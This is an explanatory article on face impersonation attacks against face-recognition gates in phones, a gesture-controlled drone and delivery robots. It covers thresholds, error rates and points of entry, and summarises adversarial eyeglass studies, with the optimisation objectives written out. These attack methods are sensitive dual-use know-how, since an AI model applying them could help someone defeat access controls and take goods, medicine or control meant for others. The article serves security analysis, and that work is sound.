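# Face impersonation attacks on systems that let a robot or device act

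## How a device decides that a face is authorised

A face impersonation attack is an attempt to make an automatic system accept one person's face as a specific other person's. These attacks matter most when the system acts on the result, for example by unlocking a phone, sending money from a payment app, releasing a door lock, letting a drone obey a hand signal, or opening a delivery robot's compartment. An attacker who passes the check can do whatever the rightful user could.

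Modern face recognition uses neural networks that are trained on large collections of photographs and make few mistakes on ordinary pictures. The most accurate network compared in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reaches 99.83 percent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person. This accuracy has not stopped attackers. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers from 2016 to 2024 on just the attacks staged in front of the camera, with glasses, stickers, masks and light. Other attackers tamper with the stored face or feed in false video, but all of these attacks exploit the same short chain of computations.

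### From a face to an opened lock

*A Tale of Two Errors*, an introduction to biometric testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a phone's owner enrols their face. The owner shows the camera their face from many angles, and the phone computes a mathematical representation of it and stores this as a template. If a stranger later picks up the phone, it runs the same computation on a new picture and compares the result with the template.

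The phone has to find the face before it can compare anything. A detector, now usually a neural network, draws a box around the face. Software then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and aligns the face by shifting, turning and scaling the crop until they sit in standard positions. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), a widely used method of training face recognition networks, uses five facial points for alignment and produces a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. Kilany and Mahfouz note that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an earlier network from Google, from 98.87 to 99.63 percent.

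The recognition network then turns the crop into an embedding, which in ArcFace is a list of 512 numbers. During training, the network learns to sort photographs of thousands of people by name, with a penalty that pulls embeddings of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. Engineers then remove the last layer, which assigns the names, and keep the layers that produce the embedding. These layers also work on people who were not in the training data, so a phone can enrol a new owner without retraining.

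ArcFace scales all embeddings to the same length. They then lie on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions, and only their direction carries information. The phone measures how far two directions agree by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x,t)=\cos\theta=\frac{f(x)\cdot t}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the aligned crop, $f$ the network, $t$ the template and $\theta$ the angle between $f(x)$ and $t$. The score is 1 when $f(x)$ and $t$ point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, which roughly explains why the faces of unrelated people tend to score low.

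Finally, the phone compares $s(x,t)$ with the similarity threshold $\tau$. If the score reaches $\tau$, the phone treats the two faces as the same person and releases the action. Suppose $\tau = 0.55$ and a stranger scores 0.12, so the phone stays locked. The stranger then returns wearing a pattern computed to raise the score, reaches 0.58, and the phone unlocks. In terms of angles, the pattern moved the stranger from about 83 degrees away from the template to about 55, within the phone's limit of about 57. The owner might score 0.71, or 45 degrees, on an ordinary day. The attacker therefore needs only to reach the threshold, not to reproduce the owner's face, and may look nothing like the owner to a human observer.

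A small indoor drone shows the same chain in a working machine. Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh (2026), in *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*, built a system that obeys hand signals only while it recognises its enrolled operator. It averages the embeddings of 20 face crops into a template and opens the gate when a new crop scores 0.55 or more. To stop the gate from flickering, it closes only after three consecutive frames below 0.45. One good frame therefore buys more than one frame's worth of control. (The figure 0.55 has no meaning outside the network that produced the scores; another model may need a quite different threshold.)

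Many commercial systems run other checks before comparing faces. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, describe three checks that an attack must pass in turn: liveness detection, which is meant to reject photographs and masks, an image quality test, and face matching. They attacked with printed portraits of the target and found that once a portrait had passed the liveness check with a good quality score, face matching was little further obstacle, as would be expected for a portrait of the right person.

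### Error rates, and the person they leave out

Two kinds of mistake follow from having a threshold, and engineers measure both by running large numbers of comparisons:

$$\text{false accept rate}(\tau)=\frac{\text{impostor comparisons with } s\ge\tau}{\text{all impostor comparisons}}$$

$$\text{false reject rate}(\tau)=\frac{\text{genuine comparisons with } s<\tau}{\text{all genuine comparisons}}$$

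Raising $\tau$ lowers the false accept rate and raises the false reject rate. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. It is a convenient single number for comparing models, but that threshold is not necessarily a sensible setting for a device. On the drone's offline test images, the two rates are equal at a threshold of 0.18, but Salih and colleagues set it to 0.55 because a false accept gives the wrong person control, while a false reject only means repeating a gesture. The higher threshold led to far more rejections of the real operator in flight.

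NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's rules for logging people in, require a false accept rate (which NIST calls the false match rate) of at most one in 10,000 and recommend a false reject rate under 5 percent. They also cap consecutive failures at 50, or 100 if the system has effective liveness detection. This is strong protection against casual misuse. If fifty strangers each tried once, the chance that any of them got in would be about half a percent.

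But the guidelines specify that testers measure the false accept rate on "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own faces and make no attempt to resemble anyone. The rate is therefore the probability that a stranger's face, picked by chance, scores high. An attacker instead searches for an input that scores high. A low false accept rate shows that such inputs are rare among strangers' faces, but it isn't evidence that they are hard to find. A photograph of the owner is one such input, and it is very easy to get because, as NIST points out, faces are not secrets and anyone can obtain a facial image by taking a picture.

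A stricter threshold does little against a photograph of the owner. The network is designed to place every picture of a person in the same region, so a good photograph scores nearly as high as the owner, and a threshold high enough to refuse the photograph will often refuse the owner too. A stricter threshold works better against computed patterns. The attack in the invented example fails at $\tau = 0.60$ because its score is 0.02 too low, but tests on strangers' faces cannot show how much more work the attacker would need to raise it by that amount.

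Mohan (2018), in *Better Biometrics in Android P*, explained that Google had added separate measures for deliberate attacks because neither the false accept rate nor the false reject rate accounts for an active attacker. The current rules in Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* sort face, fingerprint and iris systems into three classes. All three must meet the same false accept rate, one in 50,000, and the same false reject rate, 10 percent. However, the top class may accept at most 7 percent of attempts with fakes such as photographs and masks, while the bottom class may accept between 20 and 30 percent. These are limits for certification, not measurements of particular phones, but they show that two devices with identical error rates can differ greatly in how well they resist someone holding up a picture.

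### Who is this, and may they do this?

The phone in the example uses one-to-one verification, which compares one face with one template to decide whether they match. A door terminal in an office may have to compare a face with the templates of all enrolled staff, and each additional template gives a stranger another chance to match. With 500 employees and a false accept rate of one in 10,000 per comparison, a random visitor would match somebody about 5 percent of the time if the comparisons were independent. Such a system needs a stricter threshold than a phone.

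Much attack research has used a simpler design, in which the network picks a name from a closed list. *FaceSec*, a framework by Tong, Chen and colleagues for testing the robustness of face recognition, calls this the closed-set case. Everyone the system will meet is already in its training data, and identification is ordinary classification. The plain form of this design has no threshold, so the network always returns a name, even for a stranger, and an impersonation succeeds when the target's name scores highest. A lock also requires the score to reach a fixed level. Among the five systems that Tong and colleagues tested, the open-set ones, which compare embeddings as a phone does, were more vulnerable than the closed-set ones under several kinds of attack. Success rates from one design are a poor guide to success rates on the other.

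A face match establishes at most who is present. Whether that person may do what they are asking to do is a separate decision. NIST's *Glossary* defines authentication as the process by which someone demonstrates that they are the holder of an account, and authorising as deciding to grant access. On Android, what a recognised face gives access to depends on the face system's class, which reflects how well the system resists fakes. A system in the lowest class may unlock the phone but may not authenticate the user to other apps. One in the middle class may do both, but only one in the top class may also release the cryptographic keys that apps tie to a user's identity.

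When a machine takes orders, the person giving them may not be the person whose face it recognised. The drone checks that the operator's face is in view and that a hand is making a signal, but it doesn't check that the hand is the operator's. A bystander next to the operator could in principle steer it without impersonating anyone. Salih and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their gate, which has no liveness detection, is a guard against accidental control by bystanders and not a security mechanism. Phones have a milder form of the problem. A front camera may capture the owner's face while the owner is doing something else, so NIST requires an explicit act in such cases, such as tapping a button, to show that the person meant to log in.

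### Where an attacker can step in

Followed from the beginning, the chain offers six points of entry.

- At enrolment, an attacker who slips their own face, or a blend of two faces, into the stored template can later pass without any disguise.
- In the scene, the attacker wears, holds or projects something that changes what the camera records. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes an unusual variant that uses the space between camera and face: a stage illusion from the nineteenth century lays the target's features optically over the attacker's. It needs no access to the recognition model.
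- At the camera, the attacker replaces the sensor with a device or program that imitates one.
- In the data stream, the attacker inserts false images between the camera and the recognition software. Android calls a biometric pipeline secure only if someone who has taken over the operating system still cannot do this.
- In the model, the attacker plants malicious examples in the training data. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) follows common usage in calling this poisoning, as opposed to evasion, which alters the input at the moment of use.
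- At the decision, someone who can lower the threshold or forge the "match" signal to the lock needs no face at all.

A presentation attack is made in front of the camera, while an injection attack puts false images into the data stream, either behind the camera or in place of it. They call for different defences, because a test for a living person in front of the camera is of little use if the images did not come from that camera. NIST therefore recommends that whoever relies on the result also establish which sensor produced it.

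### What the attacker wants and knows

Attackers also differ in their goals. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) distinguishes dodging attacks, in which the person only wants to escape recognition, from impersonation attacks, in which they want the model to take them for one specific individual. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation", and many papers call the two types untargeted and targeted attacks. Dodging is easier because of the geometry of embeddings. The region that counts as a given person is a small cap on a sphere in 512 dimensions, and nearly all of the sphere lies outside it. An attacker can dodge by leaving their own cap in any direction, but to impersonate someone they have to enter that person's cap.

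Defenders may reasonably worry more about dodging, the easier attack. *StyleAT* (2026), a study of defences, concentrates on it because the attacker's greater freedom makes it harder to stop. For a lock, impersonation matters more, because a person the phone fails to recognise stays locked out. A high success rate for dodging is weak evidence that a stranger can get in.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. The gradients show how the output responds to small changes in the input. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and observe the results. *StyleAT* adds an intermediate grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the recognition model but not the defence around it.

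A black-box attacker can in principle proceed by trial and error, but Cao and colleagues report that such attacks usually take ten thousand to a million queries. A device that follows NIST's rules stops accepting faces after at most 100 consecutive failures. Attackers therefore tend to compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Tong and colleagues found that knowing the target's network architecture helped attackers significantly more than knowing its training data. A manufacturer that uses a well-known published architecture therefore reveals the more useful of the two, even if its training data is private.

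### The general form of an adversarial perturbation

Computed attacks, whether on paper, in light or in pixels, solve versions of one problem. For impersonation it reads:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; s\big(x+M\odot\delta,\;t\big)$$

The attacker starts from an image $x$ of their own face and looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the result as similar as possible to the target's template $t$. The mask $M$ contains a 1 for every pixel the attacker may alter and a 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes. The attack works if the score for the best permitted change, $\delta^{*}$, reaches $\tau$. This adapts the general formula of Tong and colleagues to a lock that compares faces by cosine similarity. Attackers rarely have the template itself, but they can get a good enough substitute by putting a photograph of the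 target through the network.

A white-box attacker can solve the problem by following the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker raises the score. Many small, nearly invisible steps add up to the about 26 degrees that the stranger in the example had to cover.

The limits on the change determine the kind of attack. In the classic digital version, the mask covers the whole image and the change must stay tiny, $\lVert\delta\rVert_p<\varepsilon$, so that a person looking at the picture notices nothing. An attacker cannot wear such a perturbation, so physical attacks use a mask that confines the change to a small area, such as a spectacle frame or a sticker, where the pattern can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. Wang and colleagues write the altered image as $(1-M)\odot x+M\odot p$, where the pattern $p$ replaces the skin beneath it. Because printing, lighting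 and head movement all distort the pattern before it reaches the network, attack designers commonly maximise the average score over many simulated conditions instead of the score of a single image.

How inconspicuous an attack has to be depends on who is watching. Cao and colleagues surveyed people in the industry, who saw more danger in visible attacks that are cheap and easy to carry out, whereas academic work has usually treated invisibility as the mark of a dangerous attack. The industry view seems right for an unattended door, since nobody is there to notice.

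Researchers report the outcome as an attack success rate, which depends heavily on the unit counted. Android counts attempts, each running from the moment someone presents a face to the moment the phone responds. Other studies count video frames. If 5 percent of frames pass and one passing frame opens the lock, an attacker would succeed 87 percent of the time over 40 independent frames, or about two seconds of video. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but a small share of accepted frames can still let the attacker in.

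## Drones and delivery robots that obey or serve a recognised face

A few robots now obey people whose faces they recognise, or deliver goods to them. A robot that accepts the wrong person can make an unwanted movement or hand over someone else's parcel. Few error rates have been published for these robots. The most complete are for IGATE, the gesture-controlled drone already mentioned, which Salih and colleagues built at Université Paris-Saclay.

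### Enrolling an operator in 20 frames

IGATE runs on a DJI Tello EDU, an 87-gram indoor quadcopter with one camera and no sensors for avoiding obstacles. The drone sends compressed video by radio to a PC, which does all the computing. The PC looks for hands in every second frame and for faces in every fourth, and turns what it finds into a flight command, typically in about 19 milliseconds. An error does little damage at this weight, but a direction held for six seconds carries the drone about 3.9 metres. In one university building with many wireless access points, the radio link became so unreliable that an emergency stop failed while the drone was in the air.

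To enrol at the start of each session, the operator faces the camera while the PC collects 20 face crops and averages them into a template. Averaging preserves the features common to all the crops and reduces the effect of a blink or blur in any one of them. The PC keeps the template only in memory for the session, so an attacker has no stored file to steal or replace. However, the system treats whoever enrols at launch as the operator, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who enrols first.

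From then on the gate is either open ($a=1$), so that the drone accepts gestures, or closed ($a=0$). Each new similarity score $s_n$ updates it:

$$a_n=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_n\ge 0.55\\ 0 & \text{if the last three scores were all below } 0.45\\ a_{n-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The last line makes the gate's state depend on its previous state. Suppose the operator scores 0.57, then 0.50, 0.43, 0.44 and 0.47 while turning away. The gate opens at 0.57 and stays open because only two scores in a row, 0.43 and 0.44, were low. A person who walks up to a closed gate and scores 0.50 remains locked out, although the operator kept control with the same score. Using two thresholds reduces rapid switching, as separate on and off temperatures do in a thermostat. On the same data, using two thresholds instead of one cut the drone's flight mode changes from 78.5 to 15.7 a minute.

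The memory also helps impostors. Under a single threshold, no impostor frame opened the gate, but with the two-threshold rule the gate was open during 5.6 percent of impostor frames, across 20 trials in which it otherwise turned the impostor away. None of these people reached the opening score, so the gate must already have been open when they came into view, presumably because of the operator's last good frame, and they briefly had control. They were ordinary people showing their own faces. Someone wearing a computed pattern would find it easier to keep the gate open than to open it, since keeping it open requires coming within about 63 degrees of the template, compared with about 57 to open it.

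### Why the gate opens at 0.55 and not at 0.18

Salih and colleagues first ran a conventional test of the face network on still images. They compared 76 pictures of the operator with 100 webcam pictures of other people and about 13,000 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The equal error rate was 0.32 percent, at a threshold of 0.18. This cannot simply be the share of the operator's pictures that were rejected, because one rejection out of 76 would be 1.3 percent. Comparisons with the 0.32 percent figure are therefore rough.

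In the air the same network did much worse. The table shows how often each rule rejected the real operator.

| Where | Rule | Frames | Operator rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| In flight | single threshold, 0.18 | 684 | 7.3% |
| In flight | single threshold, 0.55 | 684 | 35.1% |
| In flight | two thresholds, 0.55 and 0.45 | 684 | 19.3% |
| On the ground | single threshold, 0.55 | 2,792 | 16.7% |
| On the ground | two thresholds, 0.55 and 0.45 | 2,792 | 9.2% |

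Changing from still pictures to the drone's own video raises rejections from 0.32 to 7.3 percent. Video compression, motion blur, changing light and the moving camera are likely causes. Another possible cause is that IGATE skips the alignment step. Its network was trained on aligned faces but receives plain crops from a different detector. Nobody has measured these effects separately. The stricter threshold has a larger effect than the poor video, raising rejections from 7.3 to 35.1 percent of the same frames. The two-threshold rule lowers that rate by about 16 percentage points.

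Distance sets a harder limit. In a ground test with 5,103 frames at eight marked distances, the gate admitted the operator in 80 to 95 percent of frames taken at 0.5 to 1.5 metres, 37 percent at 1.75 metres, and almost none from 2 metres onwards.

The long-distance frames also give the strongest reason not to use a threshold of 0.18. Past two metres, the face detector began to mark patches of the background as faces, and the network compared them with the template. Their scores averaged 0.177, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so about half of them would have passed as the operator at a threshold of 0.18. An earlier version of the software also kept using a face's last known position after the face had moved away, so it compared the template with whatever was there instead. After Salih and colleagues made it discard positions older than 0.35 seconds, the share of frames with background-like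 scores fell from 56 to 20 percent.

IGATE's threshold of 0.55 appears to be strict against strangers. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, estimated that four openly available face networks need thresholds between 0.52 and 0.55 to keep false accepts to one in a million. The estimate doesn't carry over exactly, because IGATE uses a smaller network and unaligned crops.

There is less evidence on how well these systems resist a deliberate attacker. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), an adversarial sticker on one volunteer's face raised its similarity to another volunteer's from 0.03 to 0.41. That score would exceed the 0.18 threshold but fall below both of IGATE's, although the comparison is loose because the experiment used a different network. The drone's poor video might also make such a sticker less effective, since blur and compression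 would degrade its pattern as they do the operator's face, but no one has measured this.

### The operator's face and somebody else's hand

IGATE has no liveness detection and is meant only to prevent accidental control by bystanders. Salih and colleagues tested it with other people's faces but not with a photograph of the operator, which nothing in the design would reject.

The other limit stated in the paper is that the software never links the commanding hand to the operator's face. Even a perfect face check would not fix this. The hand detector passes on only one hand, so if the operator and a visitor both raise a hand, the drone may follow the visitor's. In the paper's words, the gate establishes "operator presence rather than command provenance", meaning it confirms that the operator is there but not that the operator gave the command.

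The two limits make each other worse. An attacker would not have to hide behind a photograph of the operator, because having the photograph somewhere in view and using their own hand would be enough. Liveness detection would stop the photograph attack but not a visitor standing beside the real operator, who is alive and correctly recognised. To stop the visitor, the software has to establish which body the hand belongs to. Salih and colleagues call this the most valuable extension of their system and suggest doing it by detecting whole persons.

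Any machine that takes instructions from across a room, whether by voice or gesture, has the same problem. Its false accept rate, however low, therefore measures only part of the risk.

### Robots that hand over goods

A delivery robot has a simpler task than the drone because it only has to recognise one person at one moment and then open its door. Hyundai Motor (2024) presented DAL-e Delivery, an indoor robot that carries up to 16 cups of coffee or 10 kilograms of goods and rides the lifts by itself. On arrival, it identifies the recipient with its camera and opens without requiring a password. The company planned to use it at Factorial Seongsu, an office building in Seoul, and Hyundai Motor Group later announced that occupants could have it deliver drinks.

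Hyundai Motor gives the accuracy of the face recognition as 99.9 percent, certified by the Korea Internet and Security Agency. It is hard to judge security from this figure because it combines false accepts with false rejects, and the announcement doesn't list them separately. If all the errors were strangers let in, one stranger in a thousand would pass, ten times as many as NIST allows for logging in. If they were all recipients turned away, the figure would contain no information about strangers. In either case, it doesn't measure how the system responds when somebody holds up a picture of the recipient.

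Hyundai Motor Group's *HMG Robotics Lab Envisions a "Robot Intelligence Society"*, an interview with the developers, describes how the company's face recognition system, Facey, detects fakes. The engineer responsible for Facey says it uses ordinary flat images because the depth scanners in phones, though accurate, have too short a range for robots and buildings. Facey combines software that examines the normal camera image with infrared cameras, which the engineer says prevents a photo or a screen from passing as a live person. The laboratory also carries out penetration tests, in which its own staff or contractors try to break in. These are the maker's statements about its own product. They may well be right, and they are more than IGATE offers, but the interview gives no count of the fakes tried or accepted and does not mention masks or computed patterns.

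For convenience, a user registers once, and the same face profile works with both the building's gates and the delivery robots. A wrong face stored at enrolment would therefore open the gates as well as a robot's coffee compartment.

Impersonation is more dangerous when the robot carries medicine. *Development of An Autonomous Medicine Delivery Robot Using Facial Recognition* (Kim and Kim, 2023) describes a prototype that two undergraduates at Chonnam National University built to reduce contact between nurses and infectious patients. They mounted a locked box on a small research robot and added a camera and a low-power computer for recognising faces. Staff enter each patient's face, age and medicines in a database. The robot drives from the pharmacy to the bed, compares the face in front of it with the database, and unlocks the box if they match. An app then provides a second check that the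 right medicine arrived. As described, this check happens after the handover, so it can reveal that a stranger took the medicine but can't prevent it. Requiring a PIN or badge before the box unlocks would give better protection.

In Kim and Kim's trials, the robot made no mistakes. Its precision and recall were both 1, meaning that it accepted every right person and no one else. They do not report the number of trials, which is needed to put an upper limit on the true error rate. After $n$ trials without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence. A hundred perfect trials are therefore consistent with an error rate of 3 percent, and it would take about 30,000 to support a claim of one error in 10,000. The trials included a stranger, whom the robot labelled correctly, but no one who pretended to be a patient.

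### Attempts to fool a robot's camera

Security researchers have considered such impersonation, mostly by analogy. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) reviews 89 studies on the security of humanoid robots and sorts them into 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences. It lists visual spoofing among the attacks on the channels through which robots interact with people, but the evidence for visual spoofing comes from other machines. In one experiment, printed patches hid between 61 and 74 percent of people from a person-detection program. In another, light patterns computed from ordinary photographs deceived commercial 3D face authentication in 79.4 percent of cases when the system relied on depth alone.

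Surve and colleagues conclude from this that adversarial clothing could let someone impersonate a humanoid's user. The evidence does not support that conclusion, because hiding from a detector is a form of dodging, which is much easier than impersonation. The result on 3D authentication does concern impersonation, but the attackers used projected light, not clothing, and did not target a robot. It supports only the narrower claim that a robot with the same kind of depth sensor and no further checks might be open to the same attack. The survey proposes defending against attacks by flashing random coloured light at the face and checking the reflections, and by varying the pattern that the depth sensor projects.

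The survey also found no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid as of 2025. It scores three commercial robots for security, from 39.9 percent for SoftBank's Pepper to 79.5 percent for Digit, but the scores are based on data sheets, documentation and the researchers' ratings, not on attempts to break in. An attacker may not need a false face to compromise Pepper. Surve and colleagues cite an assessment which found that the robot's programming interface required no authentication, so an attacker on the network could access its cameras and microphones and switch off safety functions.

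No published experiment appears to have used an adversarial face, whether printed, worn or projected, to make a robot accept one person as another and act on the mistake. Two experiments come close in different ways.

*On Effective Human-Robot Interaction based on Recognition and Association* (Singh, 2018), a dissertation completed in 2016, describes tests of photographs and videos of faces against a login system intended for NAO, a small humanoid robot. The system asked the user to open or close the eyes and mouth in a random order. Photographs failed this liveness test, and so did recorded videos, because their movements didn't match the request. A photograph with the eyes and mouth cut out, so that the attacker's own showed through, passed the test, but the system's face comparison rejected it because it no longer looked enough like the victim. The comparison used an older recognition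 method that didn't use neural networks, and a modern network that copes better with partly covered faces might accept such a photograph.

Singh also tested a check that requires no cooperation. Two webcams, set ten centimetres apart, measured the relief of the face from the nose outwards in eight directions, because a photograph or screen is flat. The best version accepted none of 90 fakes and refused 2 of 30 real faces. By the rule used above, the true acceptance rate for fakes could still be as high as about 3 percent. The fakes were all photographs or laptop screens, and Singh left masks, which have relief, to future work. He also warned that a bent or crumpled photograph could produce some relief. The robot's movements did not depend on either test.

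*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes an attack on a small drone that follows a person, using a network to estimate the person's position from camera images. A second drone carried printed patches computed to distort this estimate. With only the two drones in the room, the victim followed the attacker along a chosen path with an average error of 0.47 metres. When a person was also present, the patch could still draw the victim away, though the person sometimes drew it back. The experiment shows that a printed pattern can steer a real drone through its camera, despite motion and changing distance. It did not involve impersonation, because the network estimates a person's position without identifying them.

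### Face networks in common

Whether laboratory attacks on face recognition would work on robots depends largely on whether the robots use the same networks. IGATE uses a MobileFaceNet, a compact network designed for phones, which its makers trained with the ArcFace method on a public collection of faces called WebFace600K. This partly matches the networks used in attack research, where ArcFace networks are among the most common targets and tools.

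Kim and colleagues exploited the similarity between face networks by using their own ArcFace network to attack others whose internals they treated as unknown. Well-trained face networks tend to arrange people in similar ways, so that two faces close together in one are close together in another. The attackers submitted 100 chosen faces to the target system and used their similarity scores against the enrolled person to estimate that person's position in their own network, then generated a face image for that position. At thresholds set for one false accept in a million, three other open networks accepted the generated face for 33 to 89 percent of the people enrolled. The lowest figure came from the network that differed from the attackers' own in architecture, training data and training method. Against a network designed to keep its accuracy at stricter thresholds, the success rate fell to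 0.13 percent.

A robot would be harder to attack than the software Kim and colleagues tested. They fed their images directly into the software, with no camera, printing or liveness detection in between, and they needed an exact similarity score for each attempt. A delivery robot that only opens or stays shut reveals much less. But if its builder uses a popular open network, attackers can run the same network on their own computers and study how it arranges faces. Hyundai describes Facey as a model its laboratory developed with its own large face collections, and does not name the architecture. That makes an exact copy harder to obtain, but attacks prepared on a public network might still work, because separately trained networks often arrange faces similarly.

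## Printed eyeglass frames, 2016 to 2019

The idea of wearing a computed pattern to pass as someone else goes back to *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). In that paper, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, printed coloured spectacle frames on paper, fixed them to real glasses and wore them in front of a camera. Some of the frames worked every time, but under conditions much easier for the attacker than a locked phone would be. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) credits the experiment with establishing the basic approach for physical attacks on face recognition.

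### Why invisible noise cannot simply be worn

The group began with digital images, simulating 20 attackers who could change any pixel on their own face. Every attempt to impersonate a randomly chosen person succeeded. The mean change to a pixel on the face was 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too small to see. They then printed and scanned a perturbation to measure how much its colours changed. The average error was 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times the mean change in the digital attacks.

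These averages don't rule out every printed perturbation. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Kurakin and others in which barely visible perturbations still misled a network after printing. But that experiment printed the entire image. An attacker at a door has to alter a living face, and nobody can recolour skin with pixel-level precision.

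The solution was to make a much stronger change to a much smaller area. Spectacle frames cover about 6.5 percent of the aligned face image, or some 3,300 of its 50,176 pixels, and the attacker may use any colour there. A smaller area needs a stronger pattern. In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) confined a digital perturbation to half of an image and then to a quarter, and the noise needed for the same impersonation rose until it was plainly visible. Visible colour is less of a problem on spectacles because people wear brightly coloured ones.

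In digital images, the frames were nearly as effective as changes to the whole face. Every impersonation succeeded against classifiers trained to recognize 10 and 143 people, as did 91.67 percent of attempts against one trained to recognize 2,622. Sharif and colleagues suspect that some attempts against the largest classifier failed because the regions it assigns to other people lie between those attackers and their targets.

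### What the pattern had to satisfy

To make a pattern that would survive printing and wearing, the group minimised a sum of three terms:

$$\min_r\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(f(x+r),t\big)+\kappa_1\,\mathrm{TV}(r)+\kappa_2\,\mathrm{NPS}(r)$$

Here $r$ is the pattern on the frames, $X$ a set of photographs of the attacker, $f$ the classifier and $t$ the target. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the weights on the second and third terms.

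The first term, the classification loss $\ell$, falls as the classifier assigns the target a higher score relative to everyone else. The sum runs over many photographs, so a single pattern has to work for all of them. A pattern computed for one photograph might fail as soon as the attacker smiled or turned slightly. The group also shifted and tilted the frames a little at each step of the computation, because real glasses don't sit in quite the same place each time.

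The second term is the total variation, which measures how abruptly colours change between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(r)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2+(r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

A pixel adds 5 to the sum if it differs by 3 from the pixel below it and by 4 from the one beside it, and adds nothing if it is in a patch of even colour. Keeping the sum low produces smooth patches, which look more natural than speckle and which a camera is more likely to record correctly.

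The third term, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot produce:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(r)=\sum_{\hat p\in r}\;\prod_{p\in P}\lvert\hat p-p\rvert$$

The non-printability score of a pixel colour $\hat p$ is the product of its distances to all the colours in a printable set $P$, so it is zero if $\hat p$ exactly matches any of them. The group obtained $P$ by printing a palette, photographing it and reducing the result to 30 representative colours. They also corrected for the printer producing slightly different colours from those requested.

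Researchers still use the score, but how much a limited palette hampers an attacker is less clear. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied patches that hide vehicles from aerial cameras. In simulation, restricting a patch to the measured colours of one printer made it more effective against three of six image-segmentation networks of the same general type, and less effective against some other models. The restriction therefore isn't always a handicap, at least for aerial patches. When they printed the patches, they could not detect any effect.

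### Six impersonations, with and without a threshold

Three of the researchers then wore the frames to attack two classifiers they had trained, one on ten people (five from the laboratory and five celebrities) and one on 143 (the three researchers and 140 celebrities). Each attacker stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their head slightly. The researchers took 30 to 50 photographs per session and chose the targets at random.

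All three dodged recognition by both classifiers in at least 80 percent of photographs. One man needed larger frames, covering 10 percent of the image, to dodge the ten-person classifier. He was the only laboratory member who wore glasses in the training pictures, so the classifier may have associated glasses with him.

Impersonation gave more uneven results. The table lists two attack success rates, each the share of photographs accepted. The first counts a photograph if the classifier gave the target the highest probability. The second also requires that probability to exceed a threshold, 0.85 for the smaller classifier and 0.90 for the larger.

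| Classifier | Attacker | Target | No threshold | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | woman, 24 | male colleague, 24 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | man, 24 (larger frames) | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | man, 41 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | man, 24 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

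On average, the threshold lowers success from 68 to 54 percent, but its effect varies by target. It removes the photographs in which the target only narrowly beat the other names. The frames for Colin Powell gave him an average probability of 0.08. He occasionally ranked first among the 143 names, but his probability never came near the 0.90 threshold. The frames for John Malkovich gave him 0.99, so the threshold made no difference. A study that reports only the most probable name therefore mixes weak results with strong ones, and only the strong ones would open a lock that uses such a threshold.

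Even attacks with low success rates may do harm, because an attacker at a device needs only one acceptance. The figure for Clive Owen is consistent with 5 of 31 photographs, and after no successes in 31 tries the true rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. Bauer, a co-author of the eyeglass papers, said in a talk called *Adversarial Machine Learning* that glasses which fool the system in 90 percent of video frames will always defeat a laptop's face login, but will not protect a protester, who has to go unrecognised in every frame.

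The thresholds were not equally strict. In the group's test, the smaller classifier accepted no ordinary impostors at 0.85, but the larger one accepted 0.4 percent of them at 0.90, which is 40 times NIST's limit for logging in. A threshold high enough to reject all of them would also have rejected almost 59 percent of genuine attempts. The two perfect scores in the table were therefore achieved against a rather lenient system, and the paper does not report results against a stricter one.

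It is also hard to predict which targets are difficult to impersonate. Li and colleagues found that digital impersonation tends to need more noise when attacker and target differ in skin colour, gender or age. Yet a 41-year-old man passed as Milla Jovovich in most photographs, while a 24-year-old man rarely passed as Clive Owen. The experiment tested only six attacker-target pairs, too few to explain the difference. The many photographs show how consistently each attacker's frames worked, but they don't make up for the small number of pairs.

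### A closed list and a known model

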